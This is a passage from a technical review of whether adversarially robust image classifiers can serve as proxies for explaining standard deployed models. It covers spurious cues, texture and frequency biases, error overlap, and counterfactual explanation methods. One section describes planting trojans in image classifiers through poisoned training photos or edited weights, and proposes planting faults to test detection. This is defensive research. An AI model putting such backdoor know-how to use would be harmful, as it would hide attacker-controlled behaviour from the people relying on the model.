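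The matching step works well between the two robust networks, which fits the evidence that robust networks represent images in similar ways. The weaker results for standard networks therefore suggest that they either rely less on the spurious features or encode them differently. One could distinguish these possibilities by instead subtracting the feeder direction found in the linear-classifier test of premise 2. A much larger gain would mean that the network relies on feeders more than SpuFix could detect. A control that subtracts a random direction would show how much of the existing gain is specific to the feature.

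### Models that can answer "no"

An ImageNet-1k classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels, and none of them is "bird feeder". When it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird", it may be choosing the closest available label. Fountains labelled "fireboat" are clearer errors because "fountain" is one of the labels.

Vision-language models that answer questions about an image can say that an object is absent. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) showed four of these models images from Spurious ImageNet and asked whether the class object was present. For comparison, they used 75 random ImageNet images per class.

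| Model | Wrong "yes", feature-only photographs | Wrong "yes", random images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The spurious features raised the error rate five- to elevenfold, even though none of these models helped to choose the photographs. The comparison tends to overstate the features' effect, because a random image usually differs from a hummingbird photograph in its whole scene, not just in lacking a feeder. Error rates of 3% to 13% are also far below the 58% or more that the ImageNet classifiers averaged on six of the classes. Much of that gap may come from these models being able to answer "no", and some from their larger and more varied training data.

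Hosseini and colleagues also searched for cues in the same 100 classes without using a robust model. GPT-4 listed objects that often accompany each class, and an object detector ranked photographs by whether they showed those objects. For each model and class, the researchers reported the cue with the largest effect. On photographs without the class object, the models' average error rates were 5% to 19% when that cue was present and at most 2% when it was absent. The newest model they tested, Qwen 3.5 from February 2026, had the highest rate, at 18.8%. Picking the strongest cue after seeing the results inflates these figures, but the results show that language models can also suggest features worth testing.

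In four of the five models, no cue raised false reports of hummingbirds by more than 0.7 percentage points. In the fifth, LLaVA-v1.6, petals raised them by 32.7 points.

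## How adversarial training changes which cues and errors a model has

Neuhaus and colleagues' robust networks were also much less accurate than the standard ones, so their test can't show how much of the confusion about feeders came from adversarial training. A cleaner comparison keeps the architecture and training data fixed and varies only ε. A robust proxy will produce false alarms about cues that adversarial training makes a model depend on more, and it will miss cues that the training removes.

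### Why resisting attacks can favour spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, start with a linear model that predicts a number *y* from a list of features. The core features determine *y*, apart from some random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information to them, so standard training with unlimited data gives them a weight of zero. For adversarial training, they prove that the expected loss is

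$$L(\theta)=\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error on unmodified inputs and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. The norm *q* depends on the attack. For ℓ2 attacks it is the ordinary length of the list of weights, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of their absolute values.

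Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature nearly always have the same value. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, an ℓ2 attacker can change the prediction by ε. If it puts 0.5 on each, it predicts almost as well, but the attacker has to split the ε budget between them and can change the prediction by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) ε, or about 0.71ε. Using the spurious feature therefore makes the model more robust to ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε at once, so splitting the weight doesn't reduce the attack's effect.

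This changes when the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the spurious feature alone gives about the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and even an ℓ∞ attacker can then change them by only ε/3. In simulations by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi with two core and three spurious features, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with ε under ℓ2 training. Under ℓ∞ training, it rose with ε only after they scaled up the spurious features.

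Their model separates core and spurious features completely, unlike photographs, and its standard version ignores spurious features, unlike real standard models. But it fits well with the theory of non-robust features, in which adversarial training discards whatever a small perturbation can reverse. A small perturbation can easily reverse faint plumage detail, but not a feeder or a stretch of water that covers thousands of pixels. A robust network that no longer uses the plumage may well rely more on the feeder, so the same change could cause both a miss and a false alarm.

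### Backgrounds in twenty robust networks

To test this on photographs, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks from the ImageNet series described earlier, with five values of ε for each of the two norms. They compared these 20 networks with standard versions of the same architectures.

Two of their tests paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and takes the new background from another image of the same class or from an image of a random class. The *background gap* is the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. For Waterbirds, they froze each network and trained only a new final layer. The other two tests add noise to the object or its surroundings, as in the studies of RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet.

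| Test | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: larger background gap than the standard network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: larger gap between expected and unexpected backgrounds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10: relative sensitivity to the object | Falls | Falls |
| Salient ImageNet: relative sensitivity to the object | Falls | No consistent fall |

The robust ResNet-50 (ε = 5 in the ℓ2 norm) lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the ImageNet-9 backgrounds became random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. These are percentages of each network's own accuracy, so the robust network's lower starting accuracy doesn't directly produce the difference.

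Lower accuracy could still explain why robust networks depend more on backgrounds. *Corner Cases* cites earlier work that found that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds, and every robust network here is less accurate than its standard version. Comparing the standard ResNet-18 with the robust ResNet-50 (ε = 1) would test this, because the two are nearly equal in accuracy. If the ResNet-50 has the larger background gap, accuracy is not the reason.

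Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also tested the networks on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects taken in people's own homes. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for robust networks than for standard ones. The corresponding ratio for ImageNet photographs with added blur or noise, which leaves the usual background in place, hardly differed between them. The researchers attribute the ObjectNet loss to spurious features, though ObjectNet also shows objects from odd angles, which could explain some of the loss.

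The RIVAL10 study by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found the same thing using hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Of all the kinds of model tested, robust ResNets were the least sensitive to the object relative to the background, and they had some of the largest losses when grey replaced the background entirely. All the models classified at least 90% of unaltered test images correctly. This reduces the accuracy problem but doesn't remove it, since the standard ResNet-50 scored 99.1% and the ε = 3 version 93.8%.

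Heatmaps did not reveal this difference. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues made heatmaps for each model with Grad-CAM, which uses the activations of a late layer, and measured how well they covered the object. The overlap was similar for all the models, including those that responded very differently to noise. Someone who found that a proxy's heatmaps resembled the deployed model's could therefore wrongly conclude that both models depend equally on the background.

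The results of the two noise tests differ on how much adversarial training it takes to reduce a network's sensitivity to the object. On RIVAL10, sensitivity was already low at ε = 1 and hardly changed at ε = 3, whereas Singla and colleagues found a drop in sensitivity on Salient ImageNet at ε = 3 but not at ε = 1. The Salient ImageNet test is closer to normal use because it covers 226,000 images in 985 classes and leaves the networks unchanged. The RIVAL10 test has about 5,000 images and requires a new final layer for ten broad classes.

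*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) partly explains the mixed results for ℓ∞ training. It analyses a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, varying how reliably the spurious feature matches the label and how easily each feature separates the classes. When the spurious feature separates the classes more easily and almost always matches the label, perturbations of either kind can increase the classifier's reliance on it. Small ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce that reliance when the match is only moderate, or when it is very strong but the core feature separates the classes more easily. The evidence is so far limited to artificial data with two features, because nobody knows how to measure this kind of separability in photographs.

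These results make a proxy with ℓ2 training at ε = 3 a poor choice for judging how much a deployed model depends on backgrounds. A proxy trained with ℓ∞ or a smaller ε would probably exaggerate this dependence less. The exaggeration does less harm when researchers only want a list of cues to investigate, since a proxy that relies heavily on backgrounds may reveal background cues that a standard network uses more weakly.

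### Texture and shape

Texture is the best-known cue that adversarial training may remove. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the *cue-conflict* test, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang and Zhu tested networks on images with either the textures or the shapes destroyed, and found that adversarial training weakens this bias towards texture.

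Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) give the most detailed comparison in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They trained robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with ε = 3 in the ℓ2 norm and compared each with the standard version. When a network's label for a cue-conflict image matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 25% of the time on average for the standard networks and 67% for the robust ones.

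They then altered ordinary photographs, using only those that both versions of a network had classified correctly, so both versions start at 100% accuracy in every row below except the first.

| Test images | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict: choices that follow the shape | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Photograph cut into squares and shuffled | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Texture replaced with a random style | 10.7% | 15.6% |
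| Reduced to pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouette only | 4.0% | 22.3% |

The robust network did better than the standard ResNet-50 on the black-and-white images and silhouettes, so lower confidence and a general sensitivity to image changes can't fully explain why it did badly on shuffled images. The standard network can often recognize an object from pieces in the wrong order, while the robust one more often needs the object intact.

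Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) dispute the cue-conflict results in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They point out that many of the images are hard to recognize. When networks can choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they name the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. They also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, since a model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A rise in the ratio may therefore mean only that the model has become worse at recognizing textures.

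They built a cleaner test in which each image shows only one cue, shape or texture. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, half of which people recognize mainly by shape (an hourglass, for example) and half by texture (a strawberry). On this test, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks showed no significant change in preference compared with a standard ResNet-50 (p = 0.489), whereas on the cue-conflict images the shift towards shape was highly significant. By their measure, adversarial training doesn't improve the use of either cue.

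That result calls for caution because Kim and colleagues assumed in advance that adversarial training should not affect the preference, and counted the lack of a significant effect as evidence that their test works. They also define texture as a pattern that people can recognize in patches of various sizes, so the test may leave out the faint textures that adversarial training is most likely to suppress. The result also doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' findings on shuffled and black-and-white photographs, which involve neither conflicting cues nor a ratio.

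It is also unclear how much standard networks depend on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one kind of cue at a time and found that standard convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part. This could explain why a standard ResNet-50 can still classify images made of shuffled squares, since a square can contain a whole ear or wheel.

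On either reading, a robust proxy probably underestimates how much a standard model relies on small parts and surface patterns. If a standard model recognizes a leopard by a small patch of spots, it might also label a spotted sofa "leopard". A search for errors in a robust network that relies more on the whole animal could easily miss this one.

Examining a robust network's neurons one by one can wrongly suggest that the network has a texture bias. Chen and colleagues found that these neurons often detect simpler things than a standard network's neurons do, such as colours and textures instead of objects. They also found that each neuron responds to fewer kinds of input, which makes it easier to name. A network that decides largely by shape can still contain many neurons that detect texture, and Chen and colleagues found that some of these neurons are highly useful for classifying shapes.

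### Fine and coarse detail

Another way to divide the cues is by spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across the image. Fur and fine print are high-frequency, and a broad patch of sky is low-frequency. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on photographs that kept only the finest detail. The networks reached over 50% accuracy, although people could hardly see anything in the images without amplification.

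Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed size to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network withstood high-frequency noise much better, but made more than twice as many errors as the standard network at the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks depend more on coarse information. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*.

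*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared standard and robust networks on 17 sets of altered images in 16 broad classes. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-50 and a small XCiT transformer. The robust ResNet-50 was trained against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3, and the robust XCiT against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 4/255.

| Test images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | XCiT, standard | XCiT, robust |
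|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail only | 33.7% | 26.2% | 69.8% | 37.0% |
| Coarse detail only | 39.0% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 39.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 98.9% | 47.6% |
| Random noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 55.6% | 40.5% |
| Rotated | 73.9% | 63.8% | 81.4% | 70.7% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 63.8% |
| Cue conflict, labelled by shape | 17.4% | 44.0% | 25.6% | 46.8% |

The standard transformer uses fine detail far better than the standard ResNet-50, but with adversarial training it loses 33 points on those images, compared with 7 for the ResNet-50. So a robust proxy may miss more of the deployed model's cues when that model is a transformer, even if the proxy has the same architecture. Both robust networks also lost about 10 points when the objects were only rotated, which supports the doubt about ObjectNet.

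Both robust networks lost over 50 points when contrast changed, so an engineer who studied only the proxy might expect the deployed model to fail in fog or poor light when it would mostly still work. Yin and colleagues report the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured how much noise in each frequency band lowers a viewer's accuracy to 50%. For people, only noise within a band about one octave wide reduced accuracy much (an octave is a doubling of frequency). For 76 networks, the band was between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide. Ten of these were ResNet-50 networks that differed only in ε, and their band widened as ε rose. These results seem at first to contradict the finding about coarse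 information.

The method may be partly responsible, because it turns the photographs grey and reduces their contrast to 20% before adding noise. Robust networks do badly at low contrast, and one that is barely above 50% accuracy without noise will fall below 50% when noise is added in any frequency band. It will therefore look sensitive to a very wide band, even if it makes little use of most of the frequencies in it. Repeating the measurement at full contrast would show how much of the widening remains.

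Subramanian and colleagues also suggested that networks with narrower bands might be more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tested this by training networks to favour the human band, and they became less robust. Frequency therefore describes only part of what adversarial training does, and blurring the deployed model's input would not make it a substitute for the robust proxy.

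### Whether robust and standard models fail on the same images

For each architecture, Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of both versions of the network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the number of images both got right. We can use these figures to calculate, by subtraction, how much the two versions' errors overlap.

| Architecture | Both wrong | Only robust wrong | Only standard wrong | Standard's errors that robust also gets wrong | Robust's errors that standard also gets wrong |
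|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39.0% | 21.1% | 4.4% | 90% | 65% |
| GoogLeNet | 27.1% | 29.3% | 3.1% | 90% | 48% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.7% | 21.4% | 3.2% | 87% | 49% |

The errors overlap much more here than in the worked example with two features, where the standard classifier made fewer than 5% of the robust one's errors. The standard ResNet-50 fails on 49% of the images that the robust one gets wrong, about twice its overall error rate of 24%. The two networks are both right or both wrong on 75% of images. This figure has to be below 82% because their accuracies differ, and it would be 54% if their errors were independent.

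This overlap in errors supports the use of proxies, but less strongly than it appears to, because some photographs are blurred, cluttered or mislabelled, and nearly any network gets them wrong. The counts also don't show whether the two networks give the same wrong label. One might label a hummingbird a bee because of a flower, while the other labels it a finch because it didn't detect the beak. The natural baseline would be the overlap between two standard ResNet-50 networks trained with different seeds.

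For someone worried about misses, the most useful images are the 1,607 (3.2%) that the standard ResNet-50 gets wrong and the robust one gets right, because a proxy that classifies an image correctly can't explain why the deployed model fails on it. If many of these images shared a texture or small part, it would be a strong candidate for a cue that the robust network doesn't use.

Adversarial training also makes a network's errors more like people's. Gavrikov and colleagues measured error consistency, which is how much two observers' errors coincide beyond what their accuracies would predict. With ℓ2 adversarial training, the error consistency between the ResNet-50 and people rose from 17.9% to 23.9%. This may make a robust network's mistakes easier to understand, but the deployed model does not necessarily make the same mistakes.

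The extra errors may be concentrated in some classes. Wang, Pan and Wang list reduced fairness among the known costs of adversarial training, and in this literature fairness usually means equal accuracy across classes. Accuracy seems likely to fall more for similar dog breeds, which often differ only in small details, than for classes with a distinctive outline. If so, a proxy's errors are a less reliable guide to the deployed model's errors in the classes where the proxy's accuracy has fallen furthest below the deployed model's. Anyone with both networks can compare their accuracy on each class of the validation set.

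### Faults in the data and faults in the weights

A proxy can share a fault with the deployed model only if both had a chance to learn it. Both can learn the feeder shortcut from the same photographs. They can also both learn a fault that someone plants in the training data, provided adversarial training doesn't remove it from the proxy.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi added a colour cue to CIFAR-10. They usually tinted images from five of the ten classes red and images from the other five green, by adding 0.25 to one colour channel. Networks with standard training learned to use the tint. The more closely it matched the class, the more accurate they were on test images with the same tints, and this gain was up to four times as large when the images were attacked. Such a tint changes an image by up to 8 in the ℓ2 norm, sixteen times the ε that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. An attacker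 limited to that ε could hardly disguise the tint, so a robust proxy trained on the same images would probably learn it too.

The proxy would probably not learn a fainter fault. A *trojan* is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer of the attacker's choice whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. Suppose someone adds three white pixels to the dark corner of some training photographs and labels them all "hummingbird". With ε = 3, the adversarial attack can add or erase those three pixels in any image, so adversarial training teaches the proxy to ignore them. A standard model trained on the same photographs could learn the rule. A trigger the size of a postage stamp is far too large for the attack to add or erase, so both models could learn it.

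Other faults don't come from the shared data. An attacker can add a trojan by altering a trained model's weights, and a company can accidentally introduce a fault by fine-tuning a downloaded network on its own badly labelled photographs. A robust ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet would not be expected to contain either fault, so searching it more thoroughly, or searching several such networks, would not help. If the company adversarially trained a proxy on its own photographs, the proxy might pick up the labelling fault, but it wouldn't contain a trojan written directly into the deployed model's weights.

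Experimenters could measure the difference by planting faults in standard networks, half through the training data and half through the weights, and giving investigators only a robust proxy to find them with. The data faults should vary in size, from a few pixels to a whole background, to show at what size adversarial training starts to hide them. Because the experimenters would know every fault, they could count how many the investigators missed.

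## Getting explanations from the deployed model itself

A separately trained proxy can't reveal a fault that exists only in the deployed model's weights. Several groups have therefore tried to use the deployed model in producing explanations as readable as a robust model's. These explanations may still not describe the deployed model. A simple check is to replace it with a different model. If the explanation hardly changes, most of it came from something other than the deployed model.

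### Training an explainer on robust heatmaps

Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, attach a small network, the explainer, to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. The explainer turns that layer's activations into a heatmap the size of the image. Its training targets come from a second ResNet-18, trained adversarially with ε = 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For each image, they average this robust network's input gradient over many noisy copies, a method called SmoothGrad. They then minimize

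$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|E(h)-g(f',x)\|_2\big],$$

where *L* is the usual classification loss, *h* is the layer's activations, *E* is the explainer, $g(f',x)$ is the robust network's heatmap and λ is 0.35.

The second term rewards the explainer for copying the robust heatmap, and no term in the loss trains it to show what the standard classifier relies on. Suppose the robust network relies on a feeder and the standard network relies on the bird's beak. As long as the standard network's activations show where the feeder is, the explainer can lower its loss by highlighting the feeder. Minimizing this loss also trains the classifier and the explainer together, so the second term may alter the classifier's features. To explain a finished model without changing it, a company would have to freeze the model and train only the explainer.

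Their faithfulness test resembles Shah and colleagues', but it replaces the highest-ranked pixels with an average value before training the new network, so lower accuracy means a better heatmap. The table shows the results with 80% of pixels replaced. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Source of the ranking | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.2% | 38.3% |
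| Standard network's gradient | 80.0% | 36.8% |
| Standard network's SmoothGrad | 69.9% | 32.7% |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad | 63.7% | 26.5% |
| Occlusion of the standard network's input | 57.7% | 24.1% |
| Explainer trained on robust heatmaps | 54.9% | 19.8% |
| Explainer trained on standard heatmaps | 81.5% | 37.9% |

Zeng and colleagues also found that the robust network's gradient did better on this test than the standard network's own gradient, and concluded that it explains the standard network more faithfully. The test can't support that conclusion, because a heatmap gets the same score whichever model it is supposed to explain.

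The second test replaced the weights in the network's last block with random numbers, which visibly changed the explainer's heatmaps. This shows that the explainer uses the standard network's activations. But scrambling those activations would also change the heatmaps of an explainer trained to mark the sky, so passing the test is weak evidence that the heatmaps show what the network relies on.

In the last row of the table, the same explainer was trained on the standard network's heatmaps and did barely better than a random ranking, so its advantage comes from the robust heatmaps. It appears to imitate the robust network, using the standard network's activations mainly to locate the object. One could test this directly by training explainers for two standard classifiers, only one of which relies on a planted shortcut, with the same robust heatmaps as targets. If the two explainers still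 produce similar heatmaps, they aren't describing their classifiers.

Occlusion doesn't require a robust network. It covers one small patch of the image at a time and records how the standard network's output changes, so every value in the heatmap is a measurement of that network. It came close to the explainer's score, but took 1,875 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 9 for the explainer. At that speed, three hundred images would take about nine minutes, which is acceptable for an investigation, although ImageNet photographs would take longer.

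The supplementary material (2021) compares different strengths (ε) of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The pixel-replacement score was not strongly linked to ε, but the heatmaps looked more like the input photograph as ε rose. Such heatmaps are easy to read, but they may contain less information about any model. At the strongest ℓ∞ setting, 16/255, accuracy with 80% of pixels replaced was 71.7%, slightly worse than with the standard network's SmoothGrad.

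### Cone projection

A *counterfactual explanation* of an image is a slightly changed version that the model assigns to a different class. If adding a feeder beside a finch makes the model label the image "hummingbird", the model may be using feeders to identify hummingbirds. Following a standard model's gradient in pixel space usually produces an adversarial example, with no visible change to learn from.

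Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, make the changes with a diffusion model. They add noise to a photograph, then remove it step by step, each time pushing the image towards the new class and penalising distance from the original. When they used the gradient of a standard Swin transformer for this push, hardly anything visible changed. So they took the gradient of a robust ResNet-50 and restricted it to directions within 30° of the deployed model's gradient.

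Let *v* be the deployed model's gradient and *w* the robust model's. If the angle between them is at most α = 30°, the method uses *w*. Otherwise it uses the nearest direction on the edge of the cone around *v*:

$$u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of *w* perpendicular to *v*. Because *u* is only 30° from *v*, a small step along it raises the deployed model's score cos 30°, or 87%, as fast as a step along *v* itself.

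The earlier two-feature example shows what this guarantee does not cover. The standard classifier's score is *r* + 40*n*, so its gradient is *v* = (1, 40). The robust classifier uses only *r*, so its gradient is *w* = (1, 0), at an angle of 88.6° to *v*. The projection turns *v* by 30° towards *w*, which gives *u* = (0.52, 0.85).

A step of length 1 along *v* changes *r*, the visible feature, by 0.02. A step of the same length along *u* changes *r* by 0.52, enough for a person to notice, and raises the standard classifier's score by 0.52 + 40 × 0.85, or about 35. Only 1.5% of that rise comes from *r*. Anyone looking at the result would attribute the rise to the visible change, although *n* caused nearly all of it. The guarantee covers the step as a whole, and the part that people can see may contribute almost nothing to the deployed model's answer.

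Two gradients in a space with nearly 200,000 dimensions tend to be almost perpendicular. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) measured the angles between the two models' gradients while generating 100 counterfactuals and found that 97.73% exceeded 60°. Nearly every step therefore mixed about 0.87 parts of the deployed model's gradient with 0.5 parts of a component taken from the robust model. The diffusion model probably removes much of the deployed model's part, which looks like noise, and keeps the robust model's. When Farid and colleagues left out the deployed model, the counterfactuals in their examples looked almost the same. They conclude that the changes a counterfactual makes to an image can't be attributed solely to the deployed model.

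Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran the replacement check in its strictest form. They used the method to "explain" an AlexNet with random weights, which has learned nothing, and tested whether other classifiers assigned the resulting images to the new class. The table gives the share of images each classifier assigned to that class, with and without cone projection. The robust ResNet-50 in the last row also supplied the gradients for the projection.

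| Judging classifier | ConvNeXt-L explained, with projection | Without | Random network explained, with projection | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (trained) | 36% | 6% | 23% | 4% |
| UNet | 40% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| Swin-L | 54% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 28% | 1% | 21% | 1% |

With projection, up to 23% of the images moved to the new class even when the explained network was random and had no information about that class, so those changes came from the robust model. For three of the four judges, the random network's figure is more than half of the ConvNeXt-L's. The result with Swin-L as the judge is more encouraging, at 54% for the ConvNeXt-L and 14% for the random network, so the ConvNeXt-L does influence the images.

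Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the explained model doesn't assign to the new class. This rejects all of the random network's images but would keep 95% of the ConvNeXt-L's, along with whatever the robust model contributed to them. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), which applies cone projection to eye disease, reports that its counterfactuals were almost as good with the robust classifier alone.

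The image generator also has biases, which can appear in a counterfactual regardless of what the classifier relies on. A fair comparison would generate three images from each photograph, using the same random noise: one with the deployed model, one with the robust model alone and one with a second standard model. Only changes unique to the deployed model's image would be good evidence about that model. A less robust source for *w* might also help, since robust and standard networks seem to share the most features at small ε.

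### Filters, surrogates and robust distances

Farid and colleagues replaced the robust model with a filter on the deployed model's gradient. Their diffusion model can predict noise with or without the class as an input, and the difference between the two predictions gives a direction towards that class. The filter keeps the gradient at each location where its angle to this direction is below a threshold of about 45° to 55°, and sets it to zero elsewhere.

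The filter should give fewer false alarms than cone projection, because it can only delete parts of the deployed model's gradient, whereas cone projection adds content from another classifier. But the filter can still miss anything that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class. On ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50, it made the images more realistic but reduced the share that reached the new class from 98.4% to 83.1%, so much of what changes the deployed model's prediction probably lies in what the filter deletes.

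A second option is to train the proxy on the deployed model's answers. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, build a smoother copy $\hat f$ of the deployed model *f* by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat f(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixUp}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}.$$

The first term penalizes differences between the two models' output probabilities. The second discourages abrupt changes between images, the third discourages overconfident answers, and the fourth is adversarial training. The copy has the same architecture but with smoother activation functions, and its gradients guide the counterfactual.

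This proxy can learn some faults that a proxy trained on ordinary labels would never encounter. If a company fine-tuned its model on badly labelled photographs, the proxy can learn the resulting errors from the model's answers. It can learn a trojan only if the proxy's training images include the trigger. The proxy can also give the same outputs as the deployed model for different reasons, as Black and colleagues proved for gradients. Each finished counterfactual therefore has to be tested on the deployed model.

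Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network only to measure distance. They want to explain standard models, and start with a path of generated images from the original photograph to an example of the new class. They then adjust the path to minimize

$$\frac12\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z_T)),y'\big),$$

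where $g(z_i)$ is the *i*th image on the path, $h_k$ is layer *k* of the robust network, $w_k$ adjusts for the size of that layer and $\delta t$ is the spacing of the images. The first term keeps each image close to the next in the robust network's features. The second requires the deployed model *f* to assign the last image to the new class *y′*. At intervals, the method shortens the path to the nearest image that *f* already assigns to that class.

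The deployed model limits where the path can end, and the path's length is measured with the robust network. Zaher and colleagues argue that this distance penalizes brittle changes. But a change that leaves the robust features unaltered adds nothing to the first term of the formula. The protection against adversarial examples may therefore owe much to the image generator and to starting from a real member of the new class.

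Some newer methods guide the edits with text or additional supervision. *FiRe* (2026) excludes them from its direct comparisons because they use information from outside the explained classifier. This is sensible, since an edit guided by the word "hummingbird" could include a feeder just because the text model associates the two.

### Making the deployed model robust without replacing it

A different approach keeps the deployed model's weights and changes its input. *Denoised smoothing*, which Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Denoised Smoothing*, adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with a separate network *D*, and passes the result to the unchanged classifier *f*. It repeats this many times and takes the most common answer:

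$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big[f(D(x+\delta))=c\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the next has $p_B$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. For example, with σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, *R* is 0.32. On ImageNet, the method raised the share of images that a ResNet-50 provably classified correctly under perturbations of size 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 60% at that setting, about 16 points below an ordinary ResNet-50.

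Salman and colleagues tested placing a denoiser before a classifier as a defence, and state that this makes the combination robust, not the original classifier. Similarly, an explanation of the combination can describe what the deployed model *f* does with denoised photographs, but not necessarily what it does with the originals. This is still closer to the deployed model's behaviour than anything a separately trained network could provide. If *f* labels a denoised photograph of a feeder "hummingbird", the error involves the deployed weights, and one can immediately run *f* on the original photograph to see whether it makes the same error.

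The combination will still miss some features. With σ = 0.25, the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 97 for a 224-by-224 image, and any fine texture that the denoiser can't recover never reaches *f*. The denoiser can also add patterns that weren't in the image. Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce clean images and others to preserve the classifier's label, and the label-preserving ones gave the best guarantees on CIFAR-10. Those trained to reproduce clean images seem safer for explanation, because the others could learn to add patterns that *f* responds to strongly.

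Later versions use a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) warns that removing the noise over several steps accumulates errors and can leave the result substantially different from the clean image. Researchers can instead use a single denoising step. In either case, they should report how often *f* labels the denoised and original photographs differently before using the combined denoiser and *f* to explain *f*.

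One can also fine-tune a copy of the deployed model's encoder, the part that produces its neural features. Robust versions of CLIP follow this approach, which keeps the new features close to the old ones even when an attacker alters the image. A natural loss for the purpose is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\right],$$

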